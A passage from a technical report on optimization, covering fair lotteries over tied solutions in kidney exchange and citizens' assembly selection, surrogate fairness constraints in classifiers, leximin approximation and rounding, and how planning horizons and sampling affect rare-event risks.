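maximize z

subject to: (sum of pₛ over the solutions that include person i) ≥ z, for every person i

(sum of all pₛ) = 1, and every pₛ ≥ 0

The sum in the first constraint is person i's chance, so z cannot be higher than the lowest chance anyone has. In the three-person example, A's and C's chances add up to 1, so the highest possible z is 1/2.

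Large problems have too many optimal solutions to list. Demeulemeester and colleagues begin by finding out whose selection is in doubt. They solve the problem once, then solve it again for each person with that person's outcome reversed. If the best total stays the same, the person is in some optimal solutions but not others. The next stage, column generation, builds the lottery from a short list of solutions:

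1. Start with a few optimal solutions and find the best lottery over them.
2. Calculate a temporary weight for each person from the linear program. Only people with the lowest chance get a positive weight.
3. Search for the solution with the highest total under the temporary weights, while requiring the original objective to stay at its best value.
4. If adding this solution could raise the lowest chance, add it to the list and return to the first step. Otherwise the lottery is the best possible.

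For leximin, the program then fixes the chances of those who cannot get more than the minimum and repeats the procedure for everyone else. With n people, some lottery over at most n + 1 solutions is always enough.

In simulated kidney exchanges with 70 pairs, finding one optimal plan took 0.03 seconds on average. Identifying the people who were in some optimal plans but not others took about 1 second, and computing the leximin lottery took another 1.7 seconds. Demeulemeester and colleagues also tested a faster method, random serial dictatorship, which goes through people in a random order and discards the remaining solutions that exclude each person, unless that would leave none. In every kidney exchange they tried, the lowest chance of selection under this method was at least 40 percent of the highest achievable minimum.

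They warn against some common ways of speeding up the solver. Modellers often add rules that discard some of the optimal solutions. This does no harm when any optimum will do, but in a lottery it may remove the only solutions that include a particular person.

### Kidney exchange

Many patients with kidney failure have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. Kidney exchange programs let these patients swap donors, usually in cycles of two or three patient-donor pairs. A donor without a paired patient can also start a chain of transplants. Each program regularly runs software that selects a set of exchanges, often to maximize the number of transplants.

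Many kidney exchange programs also rank further objectives, according to *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (Barkel, Colley and colleagues, 2025). Spain's program maximizes, in order, the number of transplants, the number of separate exchanges, the number of spare compatibilities that could save an exchange if someone drops out, and a weighted total.

Many plans can tie for best even when the objectives are ranked. In *Individual Fairness in Kidney Exchange Programs*, Farnadi, St-Arnaud and colleagues counted the plans with the maximum number of transplants in simulated American pools. Pools of 70 had an average of 788,673 such plans, which selected 10,953 different groups of patients. Adding further ranked objectives reduced the average to 42,478 plans. The program reached its 30-minute limit before listing every plan for about half of the larger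 pools, so the true averages are probably higher.

When Farnadi and colleagues used the first plan the solver returned, the worst-off patient's chance of a transplant approached zero in large pools. Changing the solver's random seed did not change the plan. Lotteries over the optimal plans substantially raised the lowest chance without reducing the number of transplants.

Hard-to-match patients, whose antibodies rule out more than 80 percent of donors, gained little as a group from the lotteries. In the pools of 70, a lottery that kept patients' chances close together gave transplants to 49 percent of them, compared with 46 percent under the solver's first plan. A rule that gave these patients priority reached 58 percent but reduced the average number of transplants from 24.3 to 23.7. A fair lottery corrects the solver's arbitrary choice, but to favour hard-to-match patients, a program has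 to change its objective.

Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026), in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, used 25 pools drawn from an American program's records, each with 200 pairs and 10 unpaired donors. The leximin lottery gave about a one-in-five chance to pairs that the default solver almost never selected. They then treated the 25 pools as monthly arrivals and carried unmatched pairs over to the next month. The table shows the results when only two-way swaps were allowed. Waiting times are in 30-day months and include only pairs that eventually found a match.

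| Method | Pairs matched | Mean wait | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default solver | 1,243.5 | 3.71 | 11.10 |
| Shuffled input | 1,243.5 | 3.53 | 10.43 |
| Leximin lottery | 1,243.4 | 3.52 | 10.43 |

When a lottery breaks ties, the number of matches barely changes, but the mean wait falls by about 5 percent. This is probably because a pair that loses a tie under the default solver tends to lose again the next month, while a lottery gives it a new chance.

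The two research groups disagree about shuffling, which means randomizing the order of the input before running an ordinary solver. Chang and colleagues found it comparable to leximin over most of the pool, though leximin did more for the pairs least likely to get a match. In the simulations by Demeulemeester and colleagues, shuffling gave the worst-off patient less than 5 percent of the best achievable minimum chance in almost all pools of 70. The groups probably disagree partly because they measured different things, since a method can do well for most patients and still leave a few with almost no chance. Shuffling can also fail completely, as in the school example, where the solver returns the same solution in any order.

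### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly selected people who deliberate on a policy question. Organizers typically invite thousands of people and choose the panel from the 2 to 5 percent who volunteer. Some groups, such as college graduates, volunteer more often, so organizers set quotas for traits such as gender, age and education, for example 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. Every panel that meets the quotas is equally acceptable, so who gets a seat depends on the selection algorithm.

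Many political theorists and practitioners also want every volunteer to have an equal chance. With k seats and n volunteers that would be k/n, but quotas usually make exact equality impossible. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, found that the existing algorithms concentrated on meeting the quotas and did not control individual chances. Meeting the quotas is itself a computationally hard problem. The Sortition Foundation, a British organization that recruits assemblies, used a greedy algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues call Legacy:

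1. For each trait, calculate its need, which is the number of seats still required to reach its lower quota divided by the number of remaining volunteers who have the trait.
2. Find the trait with the greatest need and randomly choose one of the remaining volunteers who have it.
3. If a trait has reached its upper quota, remove all remaining volunteers who have it.
4. Repeat until the panel is full. If the volunteers run out or the panel breaks a quota, start again.

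The researchers constructed an example in which this procedure almost never selects one volunteer, a conservative woman. A panel of 200 must include at least 99 women, 99 men, 99 liberals and 99 conservatives. The volunteers are 1,000 conservative men, 999 liberal women and the one conservative woman. Choosing 100 women and 100 men at random would meet the quotas and give everyone a 10 percent chance.

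Legacy first calculates a need of 99/999 for liberals, 99/1,000 for women, 99/1,000 for men and 99/1,001 for conservatives. Liberals have the greatest need, so it picks a liberal woman. Men then have the greatest need, so it picks a conservative man, and it alternates in this way for 198 draws. In these draws, it could pick the conservative woman only if women or conservatives had the greatest need. But because she is in both groups, the remaining women always outnumber the remaining liberals by one, with the same number of required seats, so women have a lower need than liberals. For the same reason, conservatives always have a lower need than men. She can be picked only in the last two draws, and her overall chance is at most 0.2 percent.

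Real volunteers with many overrepresented traits have a similar problem. Legacy draws from people with the trait in shortest supply, which these volunteers rarely have, and it may remove them once one of their traits reaches its upper quota. In all ten assemblies that Flanigan and colleagues examined, these volunteers had some of the lowest chances of being selected.

People with the lowest chance of selection may volunteer more often, but not enough to compensate. The average chance was typically more than 100 times the lowest. Since people typically volunteer 2 to 5 percent of the time, even someone who always volunteered would do so only 20 to 50 times as often. The exclusion mainly affects groups defined by a combination of many traits. In the one assembly where the researchers checked groups defined by two traits, such as young women, Legacy represented them about as accurately as leximin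 did.

### Leximin for assemblies

Flanigan and colleagues replaced the greedy draws with an exact leximin lottery over panels that meet the quotas. They compute the lottery by column generation, using an integer programming solver to find each new panel, then draw one panel from it. The table compares the lowest chance of being selected that any volunteer had in each assembly. The Legacy figures are upper bounds with 99 percent confidence, based on repeated runs of 10,000 panels, while the leximin figures are exact.

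| Organizer | Volunteers | Seats | Equal chance (k/n) | Lowest chance, Legacy | Lowest chance, leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (a) | 312 | 35 | 11.2% | ≤ 0.32% | 6.7% |
| Sortition Foundation (b) | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | ≤ 0.17% | 4.0% |
| Sortition Foundation (c) | 161 | 44 | 27.3% | ≤ 0.15% | 8.6% |
| Sortition Foundation (d) | 404 | 40 | 9.9% | ≤ 0.11% | 4.7% |
| Sortition Foundation (e) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | ≤ 0.03% | 2.6% |
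| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | ≤ 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | ≤ 0.09% | 5.1% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | ≤ 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | ≤ 2.24% | 32.5% |
| of by for* | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | ≤ 0.03% | 4.7% |

These figures let us separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the quotas. In the Sortition Foundation's third assembly, each volunteer would have a 27.3 percent chance if all chances were equal. Leximin is exact, so no method that meets the quotas could guarantee everyone more than 8.6 percent. The drop from 27.3 to 8.6 percent therefore comes from the quotas and the mix of volunteers, and the further drop to 0.15 percent or less comes from Legacy. MASS LBP's assembly is the exception, because its quotas ruled out relatively few panels.

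The improvement affects many volunteers. In the median assembly, 46 percent of volunteers had a lower chance of selection under Legacy than anyone had under leximin. Computing the lottery took between one second and 67 minutes on a laptop. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had used leximin to select more than 40 panels.

### Manipulation, transparency and cost

Quotas give volunteers a reason to misstate their traits, even when the lottery is fair. Suppose a panel has five seats for graduates and five for people without a degree, and 90 graduates and 10 non-graduates volunteer. If everyone within a group has the same chance, a graduate has a 5.6 percent chance of being selected and a non-graduate has a 50 percent chance. If one graduate pretended not to have a degree, their chance would rise to 45 percent. To reduce this incentive, organizers would have to verify people's traits or change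 the quotas.

Barkel and colleagues describe how a hospital in a kidney exchange can withhold some of its patient-donor pairs from the shared pool and match them internally, so that more of its own patients receive kidneys. Researchers have designed mechanisms that give hospitals no incentive to do this. According to Chang and colleagues, a fair lottery built on such a mechanism also gives them no incentive to withhold pairs.

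A lottery can also make the selection easier to check. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped the organization of by for* turn the leximin lottery into a list of 1,000 panels, some repeated, numbered 000 to 999. Lottery machines drew the three digits live. Volunteers could look up how many panels they were on, so someone on 47 panels could see their chance was 4.7 percent. Rounding the probabilities to thousandths caused no meaningful loss of fairness in this case, though the researchers had not proved this would hold in general.

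A lottery over tied solutions does not lower the objective, but giving a chance to people outside those solutions can. Suppose B can either swap with A or join a three-way cycle with C and D. The cycle produces three transplants and the swap only two, so A loses because of the objective rather than a tie. Leximin would choose each option half the time, which reduces the average from 3 to 2.5 transplants.

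Chang and colleagues proved a limit on this loss. When a program allows cycles of two and three pairs, every pair that belongs to such a cycle is included in some plan with at most three fewer transplants than the maximum. In about half of their 25 pools, plans with at most one fewer transplant were enough to give every such pair some chance of being selected.

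## Relaxed constraints and surrogate objectives

An optimizer that solves an easier problem in place of the stated one can shift the balance between goals, even if it finds the easier problem's unique best solution. Researchers call the easier problem's objective a surrogate objective. An unwelcome result may come from the surrogate, from rounding its solution into a real decision, or from the original formulation, in which case solving the original problem exactly would have given the same result.

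### Fairness constraints on scores

Suppose a bank's classifier gives each applicant a score f(x) and approves everyone who scores above zero. A common fairness condition, demographic parity, requires it to approve the same share of each group. Its violation is

true gap = (share of group 1 with f(x) > 0) − (share of group 2 with f(x) > 0)

Training algorithms improve a classifier through small adjustments, guided by how each one changes the objective. The true gap gives them almost no guidance, because most small adjustments move nobody across zero. Developers therefore often replace each yes-or-no decision with the score itself:

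relaxed gap = (mean score in group 1) − (mean score in group 2)

Suppose the four applicants in group 1 score 3, −1, −1 and −1, and the four in group 2 score 1, 1, 1 and −3. The relaxed gap is zero because both means are zero, but the bank approves 25 percent of group 1 and 75 percent of group 2. In group 1, the one high score offsets the three rejected applicants' negative scores in the mean. If the bank adds 2 to every score, the relaxed gap is still zero, but the bank approves all of group 1 and 75 percent of group 2. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that adding a constant never changes the relaxed gap, even though it can change which group the classifier favours.

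They tested two versions of this constraint on six datasets, repeating each experiment ten times and requiring a relaxed gap of zero in training. In one dataset, CelebA, the task was to use 38 other attributes to predict whether a celebrity was smiling in a photograph, and the groups were men and women. The table shows the results for linear classifiers on new data. SearchFair is the researchers' own method.

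| Method | True gap | Relaxed gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Relaxed constraint (two versions) | 0.21–0.22 | 0.02 | 0.15–0.16 |
| Non-convex optimization | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| SearchFair | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

The relaxed constraint almost eliminated the relaxed gap but barely reduced the true one. With a tolerance of 0.05, it would accept the unfair classifiers and reject both fair ones. A relaxation in Laufer and colleagues' sense keeps every option that the original problem allows, so this constraint does not qualify. The fault is in the substitute constraint, since training satisfied it.

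The relaxed constraint worked better on Dutch census data, where it reduced the true gap from 0.17 to 0.03 for linear classifiers, but only from 0.16 to about 0.12 for more flexible ones. Lohaus and colleagues explain that a flexible model can satisfy the constraint by changing the scores of a few people, which hardly affects the approval rates.

Some of the failures had other causes. On data about criminal defendants, flexible models had a relaxed gap of 0.24 to 0.29 on new cases, so the relaxed constraint did not generalize from the training data. On American census data, the linear classifiers reached a true gap of zero by giving everyone the same prediction. The original formulation also allows this, because demographic parity does not require a classifier to be useful.

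### Repairing the substitute

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, give an exact formula for the error. Let d be 1 for a person the classifier approves and 0 for anyone else, and let φ be the value that the stand-in uses instead of d. Then

true gap − relaxed gap = (mean of d − φ in group 1) − (mean of d − φ in group 2)

If φ is the score itself, an approved person with a score of 20 contributes 1 − 20 = −19 to their group's sum, so a few extreme scores can dominate the sum. In three datasets, 7.61, 5.12 and 0.82 percent of people had such extreme scores, and the classifier gave almost all of them a positive prediction.

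Yao and colleagues instead use an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. If φ is within γ of d for everyone, each group's mean is off by at most γ, so the gap between groups computed with φ differs from the gap computed with d by at most 2γ. A steeper curve makes γ smaller, but it brings back the original difficulty because it is nearly flat away from zero, where its gradients are too small to be much use in training. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) describes the same trade-off for a similar curve.

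Some fairness constraints still replace approval with surrogates that grow without limit as scores rise. *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (2026) tests a solver on two such constraints.

SearchFair adds a crude stand-in for the fairness gap to the training objective with a weight λ, but chooses λ by measuring the true gap. At λ = 0 the classifier usually favours one group, and at λ = 1 the other. Lohaus and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the true gap changes continuously with λ, so it must be zero somewhere in between. SearchFair finds this point by repeatedly halving the interval. The guarantee covers fairness, up to sampling error, but not accuracy.

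A surrogate can also change the weight on fairness directly. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that combine a surrogate for accuracy with one for fairness. Decisions are in doubt for people with scores near zero, so the weight depends on how steeply each surrogate rises or falls there. The accuracy surrogate has one slope for people who should be approved and another for people who should not, while the fairness surrogate has one slope for each group. For demographic parity, Song and colleagues prove that the combined surrogate leads to the right decisions only if the difference between the two slopes is the same in both terms and some other conditions hold. If the difference is twice as large in the fairness term and the other conditions hold, the classifier makes the decisions that would be best with twice the stated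 weight on fairness. If that weight is too large, the combined surrogate may have no minimum, because training can keep lowering it by pushing some scores towards infinity.

Another repair, used in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), avoids the substitute by adjusting the decisions after training, based on each group's actual rates of correct and mistaken approvals. The constraints are linear in these rates, so a solver can find the exact optimum for the given scores. However, the bank must know each applicant's group when it decides, which SearchFair does not require.

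### Compromises that no weights select

Planners sometimes adjust the weights in a weighted sum until the result matches a compromise they already have in mind. This can fail because some Pareto-optimal options, like the university applicant Isa, are not best under any weights. Suppose a region must choose one of three sites for a clinic that will serve two towns. The last two columns show each site's weighted total for two weights on the north town.

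| Site | Benefit to north town | Benefit to south town | Total at weight 0.49 | Total at weight 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 20 | 59.2 | 60.8 |
| Central | 55 | 55 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| South | 20 | 100 | 60.8 | 59.2 |

No site is better than the central one for both towns, but the central site never has the highest weighted total. The south site has the highest total until the weight on the north town passes 0.5, when the north site overtakes it. Raising the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the clinic from one end of the region to the other, and the north town's benefit jumps from 20 to 100. Das and Dennis described this drawback of weighted sums in 1997. They also showed that evenly spaced weights usually produce unevenly spaced compromises, even when each compromise can be reached with some choice of weights.

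The solver is correct at each weight, so the problem is the formulation. If the region values both towns' benefits equally, the central site is worse, scoring 55 against 60. If the region still prefers the central site, a weighted sum does not describe its preferences. The region could instead maximize the north town's benefit while requiring at least 50 for the south town, which selects the central site.

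Another option is a lottery. Choosing the north or south site with equal probability gives each town 60 on average, more than the central site does. Alabi, Immorlica and Kalai (2018), in *Unleashing Linear Optimizers for Group-Fair Learning and Optimization*, use an ordinary weighted-sum solver to find compromises of this kind. Their algorithm sets a target for each group, calls the solver with weights based on how far the current mixture is from the target, adds the new solution to the mixture and repeats. For a small number of groups, this can optimize any objective that changes smoothly enough with the groups' results. The method suits recurring decisions, because a region that builds only one clinic will still leave one town with 20.

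In some kinds of model training, weighted sums of group losses can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, every efficient compromise between the groups. *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) cites a result that this holds when every group's loss is convex and at least one is strictly convex. A loss is convex if the loss of an average of two models is never above the average of their losses. The developer still has to find the right weights. The paper's method finds them with two linked optimizations, one that trains the model on weighted group losses and one that adjusts the weights to improve a chosen measure of fairness.

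They contrast this with adding a fairness penalty to the average loss. In three samples of American employment data, the penalty produced models that were off the Pareto frontier for men's and women's losses, so another model could have reduced one group's loss without raising the other's. The optimizer may still have worked correctly, because the penalty rewards fairness itself, and a model with higher losses may score better on it. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling down in computer vision*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers. Existing fairness methods narrowed the differences between groups by worsening performance for all of them, especially the best-performing groups. An objective that rewards equality permits this even when the optimizer solves it exactly, so developers who find this unacceptable need to change the objective.

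Some surrogates are designed to change the weights. *A Flexible Fairness Framework with Surrogate Loss Reweighting for Addressing Sociodemographic Disparities* (Xu and Dolatabadi, 2025) replaces each person's loss ℓ with (1 + ℓ)^(1+β) / (1 + β), which multiplies the person's influence on each training step by (1 + ℓ)^β. With β = 2, the multiplier is 16 for someone with a loss of 3 and 4 for someone with a loss of 1. At β = 0 everyone counts equally, and as β grows the objective approaches one that depends only on the largest loss.

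### Approximately helping the worst-off first

The leximin rule, which some researchers call leximax, maximizes the outcome of the worst-off group first, then that of the next worst-off, and so on. *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection* (Henzinger, Peale and colleagues, 2022) uses an example to show that a small error in the first step can greatly change the later ones. One option gives two groups 0 and 1, and another gives both 0.01. Exact leximin chooses the second option. If the first step allows an error of 0.01, both options pass, and the next step chooses the first option because its better-off group gets 1 instead of 0.01.

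Either result could be considered the mistake. If the estimates are precise and the worst-off group has absolute priority, the approximation has broken the rule. But Henzinger and colleagues note that someone who considers differences below 0.05 insignificant might prefer the first option. In that case, the original formulation is at fault because it gives up 0.99 for one group to gain 0.01 for another.

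With three groups, the error can also harm a group other than the worst-off. Suppose option X gives 0.01, 0.50 and 0.90, from worst-off to best-off, and option Y gives 0, 0.60 and 0.60. Exact leximin chooses X. If the first step allows an error of 0.01, the second step selects Y, and the best-off group gets 0.30 less. Henzinger and colleagues compare several definitions of an approximate solution, which give different results for X and Y when the permitted error ε is 0.01.

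| Definition | Requirement | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element-wise | No position is more than ε below its value in the exact solution | Accepts | Rejects |
| Tradeoff | Any alternative that raises a position by more than ε must lower a worse-off position | Accepts | Accepts |
| Significant recursive | At each step, keep every option within ε of the best remaining one | Rejects | Accepts |

The element-wise definition protects every position, but a step-by-step algorithm may not be able to guarantee it. The tradeoff definition always has a solution, and Henzinger and colleagues prove that it accepts exactly the options that a step-by-step algorithm could return if each step had an error of at most ε. But it allows large losses for better-off groups, as with Y. The significant recursive definition is designed to ignore small differences, so it can reject the exact solution.

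A stricter version of the tradeoff definition would count a loss to a worse-off group only if the loss was large enough to matter. Henzinger and colleagues show that this version can leave no acceptable option. In their example, four options form a cycle in which each defeats the next.

Other definitions measure error as a percentage. Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023), in *Leximin Approximation*, start with a solver that reaches at least a fraction α of the best value for a single objective. They use it to build a leximin solution with a guaranteed fraction of

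α² / (1 − α + α²)

however many objectives there are. A 90 percent solver therefore gives a guarantee of about 89 percent, and a 50 percent solver gives 33 percent. These figures depend on how one defines a leximin approximation. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) uses a weaker definition and proves that every solution meeting the one by Hartman and colleagues also meets its own, but not the reverse. Two algorithms can both promise 90 percent of leximin and still give the second-worst-off group different protection.

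### Rounding

A good solution to a relaxed problem may be impossible to carry out. Henzinger and colleagues study how to choose a committee when each group's benefit is the sum of what it gets from the members. They can compute the exact leximin solution in polynomial time if candidates can be partly selected, but they prove that finding the best committee is NP-hard if each candidate must be either selected or left out. A program that uses the easier version must round each candidate's fraction to 0 or 1.

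Suppose a committee has four seats. Five similar candidates represent group A, and the relaxed solution selects 0.4 of each. Four others represent group B, and it selects 0.5 of each. Each group gets the equivalent of two seats. But if the program rounds by seating the four candidates with the highest fractions, group B gets every seat. The relaxed solution was fair, so the rounding alone caused the unfairness. This rule systematically disadvantages any group whose support is spread over many similar candidates.

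Henzinger and colleagues instead treat the fractions as probabilities and select each candidate independently. This preserves each group's expected representation, but its representation on any one committee can be far from that. A group with two candidates, each with a probability of 0.5, has a 25 percent chance of getting no members. With 100 such candidates, it would get between 40 and 60 members about 96 percent of the time. Independent selection also makes the committee's size random, but Henzinger and colleagues describe another rounding method that fills exactly the required number of seats and keeps the expected results the same.

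## Planning with limited look-ahead and few samples

Programs that control robots, vehicles or batteries choose actions whose effects unfold over time. They can rarely work out every consequence, so they usually look a limited number of steps ahead and simulate only some of the possible futures. A program that controls many vehicles may also plan for them one at a time. These shortcuts can reduce the influence of goals whose benefits come late or depend on rare events, and of the vehicles planned last.

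### Value beyond the horizon

Planning objectives often count later rewards for less. With a discount factor g between 0 and 1, a reward t steps from now counts for g^t times its size. If an action brings the same reward r at every step, its total value is

r + gr + g²r + … = r / (1 − g)

A planner that looks H steps ahead ignores the rewards from step H onwards, which are worth g^H × r / (1 − g), or a share g^H of the total. With g = 0.99 and H = 100, this share is 37 percent.

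If every goal lost 37 percent of its value, the balance between them would not change, but goals with later rewards lose more. If one goal's rewards start at once and another's start after 50 steps, the planner counts 63 percent of the first goal's value and only 39 percent of the second's. The second goal then has about 62 percent of its stated weight relative to the first. A goal whose rewards all come after step 100 has no influence on the planner's choice.

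Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish the evaluation horizon, which is part of the problem's definition, from the planning horizon, which is a setting of the algorithm. A short planning horizon can reduce the weight on future rewards, much as a low discount factor in the objective does, even if nobody decided to care less about the future.

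The loss can also be much smaller than g^H suggests. For energy storage, *How long is long enough?* (2024) defines a horizon as long enough if no prices after its end could change the operator's current decisions. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling across Data Uncertainty, Battery Design* (2026) defines a similar point, beyond which more information about the future doesn't increase profit.

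### Estimating what comes later

Suppose a battery holds 10 MWh. Selling the energy tonight would bring $400, and keeping it as backup for a hospital tomorrow is worth $900 under the owner's objective. A planner that looks ahead only to midnight sells everything, because it assigns no value to energy left in the battery at that point.

The usual repair is to add an estimate of later value at the horizon:

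value of a plan = discounted rewards over the first H steps + g^H × (estimated value of the state at step H)

If the estimate were exact, looking one step ahead would be enough. If it is wrong by at most e, the plan's calculated value is wrong by at most g^H × e, provided the planner predicts the first H steps correctly. But the estimate has to cover every goal. If the battery's owner values leftover energy at a typical market price of $30 per MWh, the planner compares $300 for keeping the energy with $400 for selling it and still sells, because the estimate includes tomorrow's trading profit but leaves out the hospital.

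*Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2020) estimates the value beyond the horizon by assuming that a simple default rule takes over there. For a small vehicle driving among pedestrians, the rule is to speed up, hold speed or slow down depending on the distance to the nearest person. This takes later collisions into account, but it undervalues positions where a good outcome requires more skilful driving than the rule provides.

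### When a shorter horizon does better

A horizon can also be too long. If a planner's model of the world comes from limited data, a long horizon lets it find plans that look good only because of errors in the model. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting. They shorten the horizon by planning with a lower discount factor g′, which corresponds to looking about 1/(1 − g′) steps ahead, and then judge the plan by the true g. If the planner estimates the effects of each action in each state from n observations, then with probability at least 1 − δ its loss is at most

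(g − g′)R / ((1 − g)(1 − g′)) + (2R / (1 − g′)²) × √(ln(2SAP/δ) / (2n))

Here R is the largest possible reward per step, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. P is the number of policies, or rules assigning an action to each state, that could be optimal at g′ in some environment with the same rewards. The first term is the loss from neglecting the future, and it disappears as g′ approaches g. The second is the loss from using a wrong model. It grows with the horizon, partly because P grows too, and shrinks with more data. The formula predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. With g = 0.99 and g′ = 0.9, the first term alone is 90R, although no plan can be worth more than 100R.

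In 1,000 small random environments with g = 0.99, Jiang and colleagues found that the best g′ averaged less than 0.65, which corresponds to looking about three steps ahead instead of 100. The best g′ rose as the planner had more data. When the model was accurate but the search was limited, a middle depth always did best, and that depth also increased as they raised the number of simulated trajectories from 5,000 to 100,000.

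*HaM-World* (2026) used a learned model to plan on four control tasks, and the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on each. With 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 9 to 86 percent lower than with the standard 6, and planning took at least three times as long.

All these experiments measure a single total reward. The horizon that maximizes it may still leave out a late goal, and extending the horizon does not necessarily bring the plan closer to the stated weights. When the model is poor, a separate estimate of later value may account for late goals better than a longer simulation.

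### Rare events and few samples

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that earns 1 each time but has a 0.001 probability of an accident costing 2,000. The shortcut's true value is 1 − 2 = −1, so the robot should refuse it and get 0. The planner does not calculate this value directly. It simulates N futures and averages the results. If an event has probability p, the chance that none of the simulated futures includes it is

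(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

With p = 0.001 and N = 500, this is 61 percent. The table shows what the planner does.

| Accidents in 500 futures | Probability | Estimated value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 1 | Accept |
| 1 | 30% | −3 | Refuse |
| 2 | 8% | −7 | Refuse |
| 3 or more | 1% | −11 or lower | Refuse |

The estimate is unbiased, since its average over many samples is exactly −1. But the planner acts on the sign of a single estimate. When a sample includes an accident, the estimate is too pessimistic, but refusing was already the right choice, so the extra pessimism doesn't make up for the losses when a sample contains no accidents and the planner accepts. The planner accepts 61 percent of the time and loses an average of 0.61 per decision. Accepting would be right only if accidents had less than half their stated weight.

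Choosing among several options makes the problem worse. If the planner had ten such shortcuts and sampled each separately, at least one would almost always appear safe. This resembles the portfolio example, where the method favoured the assets with the most overestimated returns. Sampling can also miss rare benefits, just as it misses rare harms. An inspection that costs 1 and has a 0.001 probability of preventing a loss of 2,000 is worth carrying out, but the planner rejects it 61 percent of the time.

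Raising the penalty does not help much. If the penalty for an accident were 20,000, the shortcut's true value would be −19, but the planner would still accept it 61 percent of the time, because the penalty has no effect when the sample contains no accidents.

More samples help, but slowly. According to *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015), the typical relative error in estimating a rare event's probability p from N samples is about 1/√(Np), so N has to be much larger than 1/p. With 500 samples, the error is 141 percent of the true probability. With 10,000, it is 32 percent, and the planner accepts the shortcut only if it finds four accidents or fewer when the expected number is ten, which still happens about 3 percent of the time.

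### Sampling dangerous events more often

A planner that uses importance sampling simulates dangerous futures more often than they occur. It corrects for this by multiplying the value of each simulated future by p/q, where p is the future's true probability and q is the probability that the planner draws it.

Suppose the planner simulates an accident half the time. A future with an accident is worth −1,999 and has a multiplier of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so it contributes −3.998. A safe future is worth 1 and has a multiplier of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998, so it contributes 1.998. The average is −1, the true expected value. With 500 samples, the standard error falls from 2.8 to 0.13, and the planner almost never accepts. Without the multipliers, it would behave as if half of all trips ended in an accident.

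Luo and colleagues added this method to an existing planner. *DESPOT* (2016) describes the original planner, which considers every available action but only the observations that arise in a fixed number of sampled scenarios. In one test, Luo and colleagues used a game in which a tiger is behind the left door 99 percent of the time and the right door 1 percent of the time. The player earns 10 points for opening the door without the tiger and loses 10,000 for opening the right door when the tiger is there. The player can also listen for the tiger, which carries a 1-point penalty and gives the correct side 85 percent of the time.

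Suppose the player listens once and hears the tiger on the left. The probability that it is on the right falls to 0.18 percent, but opening the right door still loses about 8 on average. If a planner draws 500 scenarios using that probability, there is a 41 percent chance that none has the tiger on the right, and the planner may then open the door too soon. Luo and colleagues' version used importance sampling to draw the rare state 60 percent of the time. It was nearly optimal with 32 scenarios, while the original did not reach a comparable level even with 500. Importance sampling also improved results in a mine-clearing task but made no clear difference in a task without rare, costly events, which supports their explanation that the original planner was missing such events.

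They also simulated a vehicle driving among six pedestrians, with 15,000 trials for each planner. Importance sampling reduced collisions by a factor of nearly four, while travel time and total acceleration stayed about the same. The original planner's extra collisions therefore brought almost no benefit, and no sensible weights would justify them. Increasing the collision penalty barely reduced the collision rate, which suggests that the sampling caused the extra collisions, rather than the stated weight on safety.

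The method requires some knowledge of which events are dangerous. For the vehicle, Luo and colleagues examined near-collisions and chose three kinds of event to sample more often: pedestrians who suddenly change direction, repeated failures to slow down, and distracted people who walk into the vehicle. In other tasks, they used 50,000 simulations to learn what to sample. Neither approach is likely to help with a danger that is missing from both the designers' analysis and the simulator.

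### Search budget, speed and safety

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (Peridis, Troullinos and colleagues, 2026) varies the amount of search while keeping the objective fixed. On a simulated highway without lanes, each vehicle's reward is a weighted sum of terms for staying close to its own desired speed, avoiding collisions and keeping safe distances. Monte Carlo tree search simulates one sequence of actions per iteration, tries promising actions more often, and averages the results.

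The table shows the average number of collisions in an hour for a planner that considers vehicles both ahead and behind.

| Search iterations | 5,400 vehicles per hour | 9,400 vehicles per hour | 12,000 vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90.0 | 112.4 | 384.8 |
| 50 | 27.4 | 39.4 | 63.6 |
| 100 | 7.6 | 11.0 | 16.8 |
| 200 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

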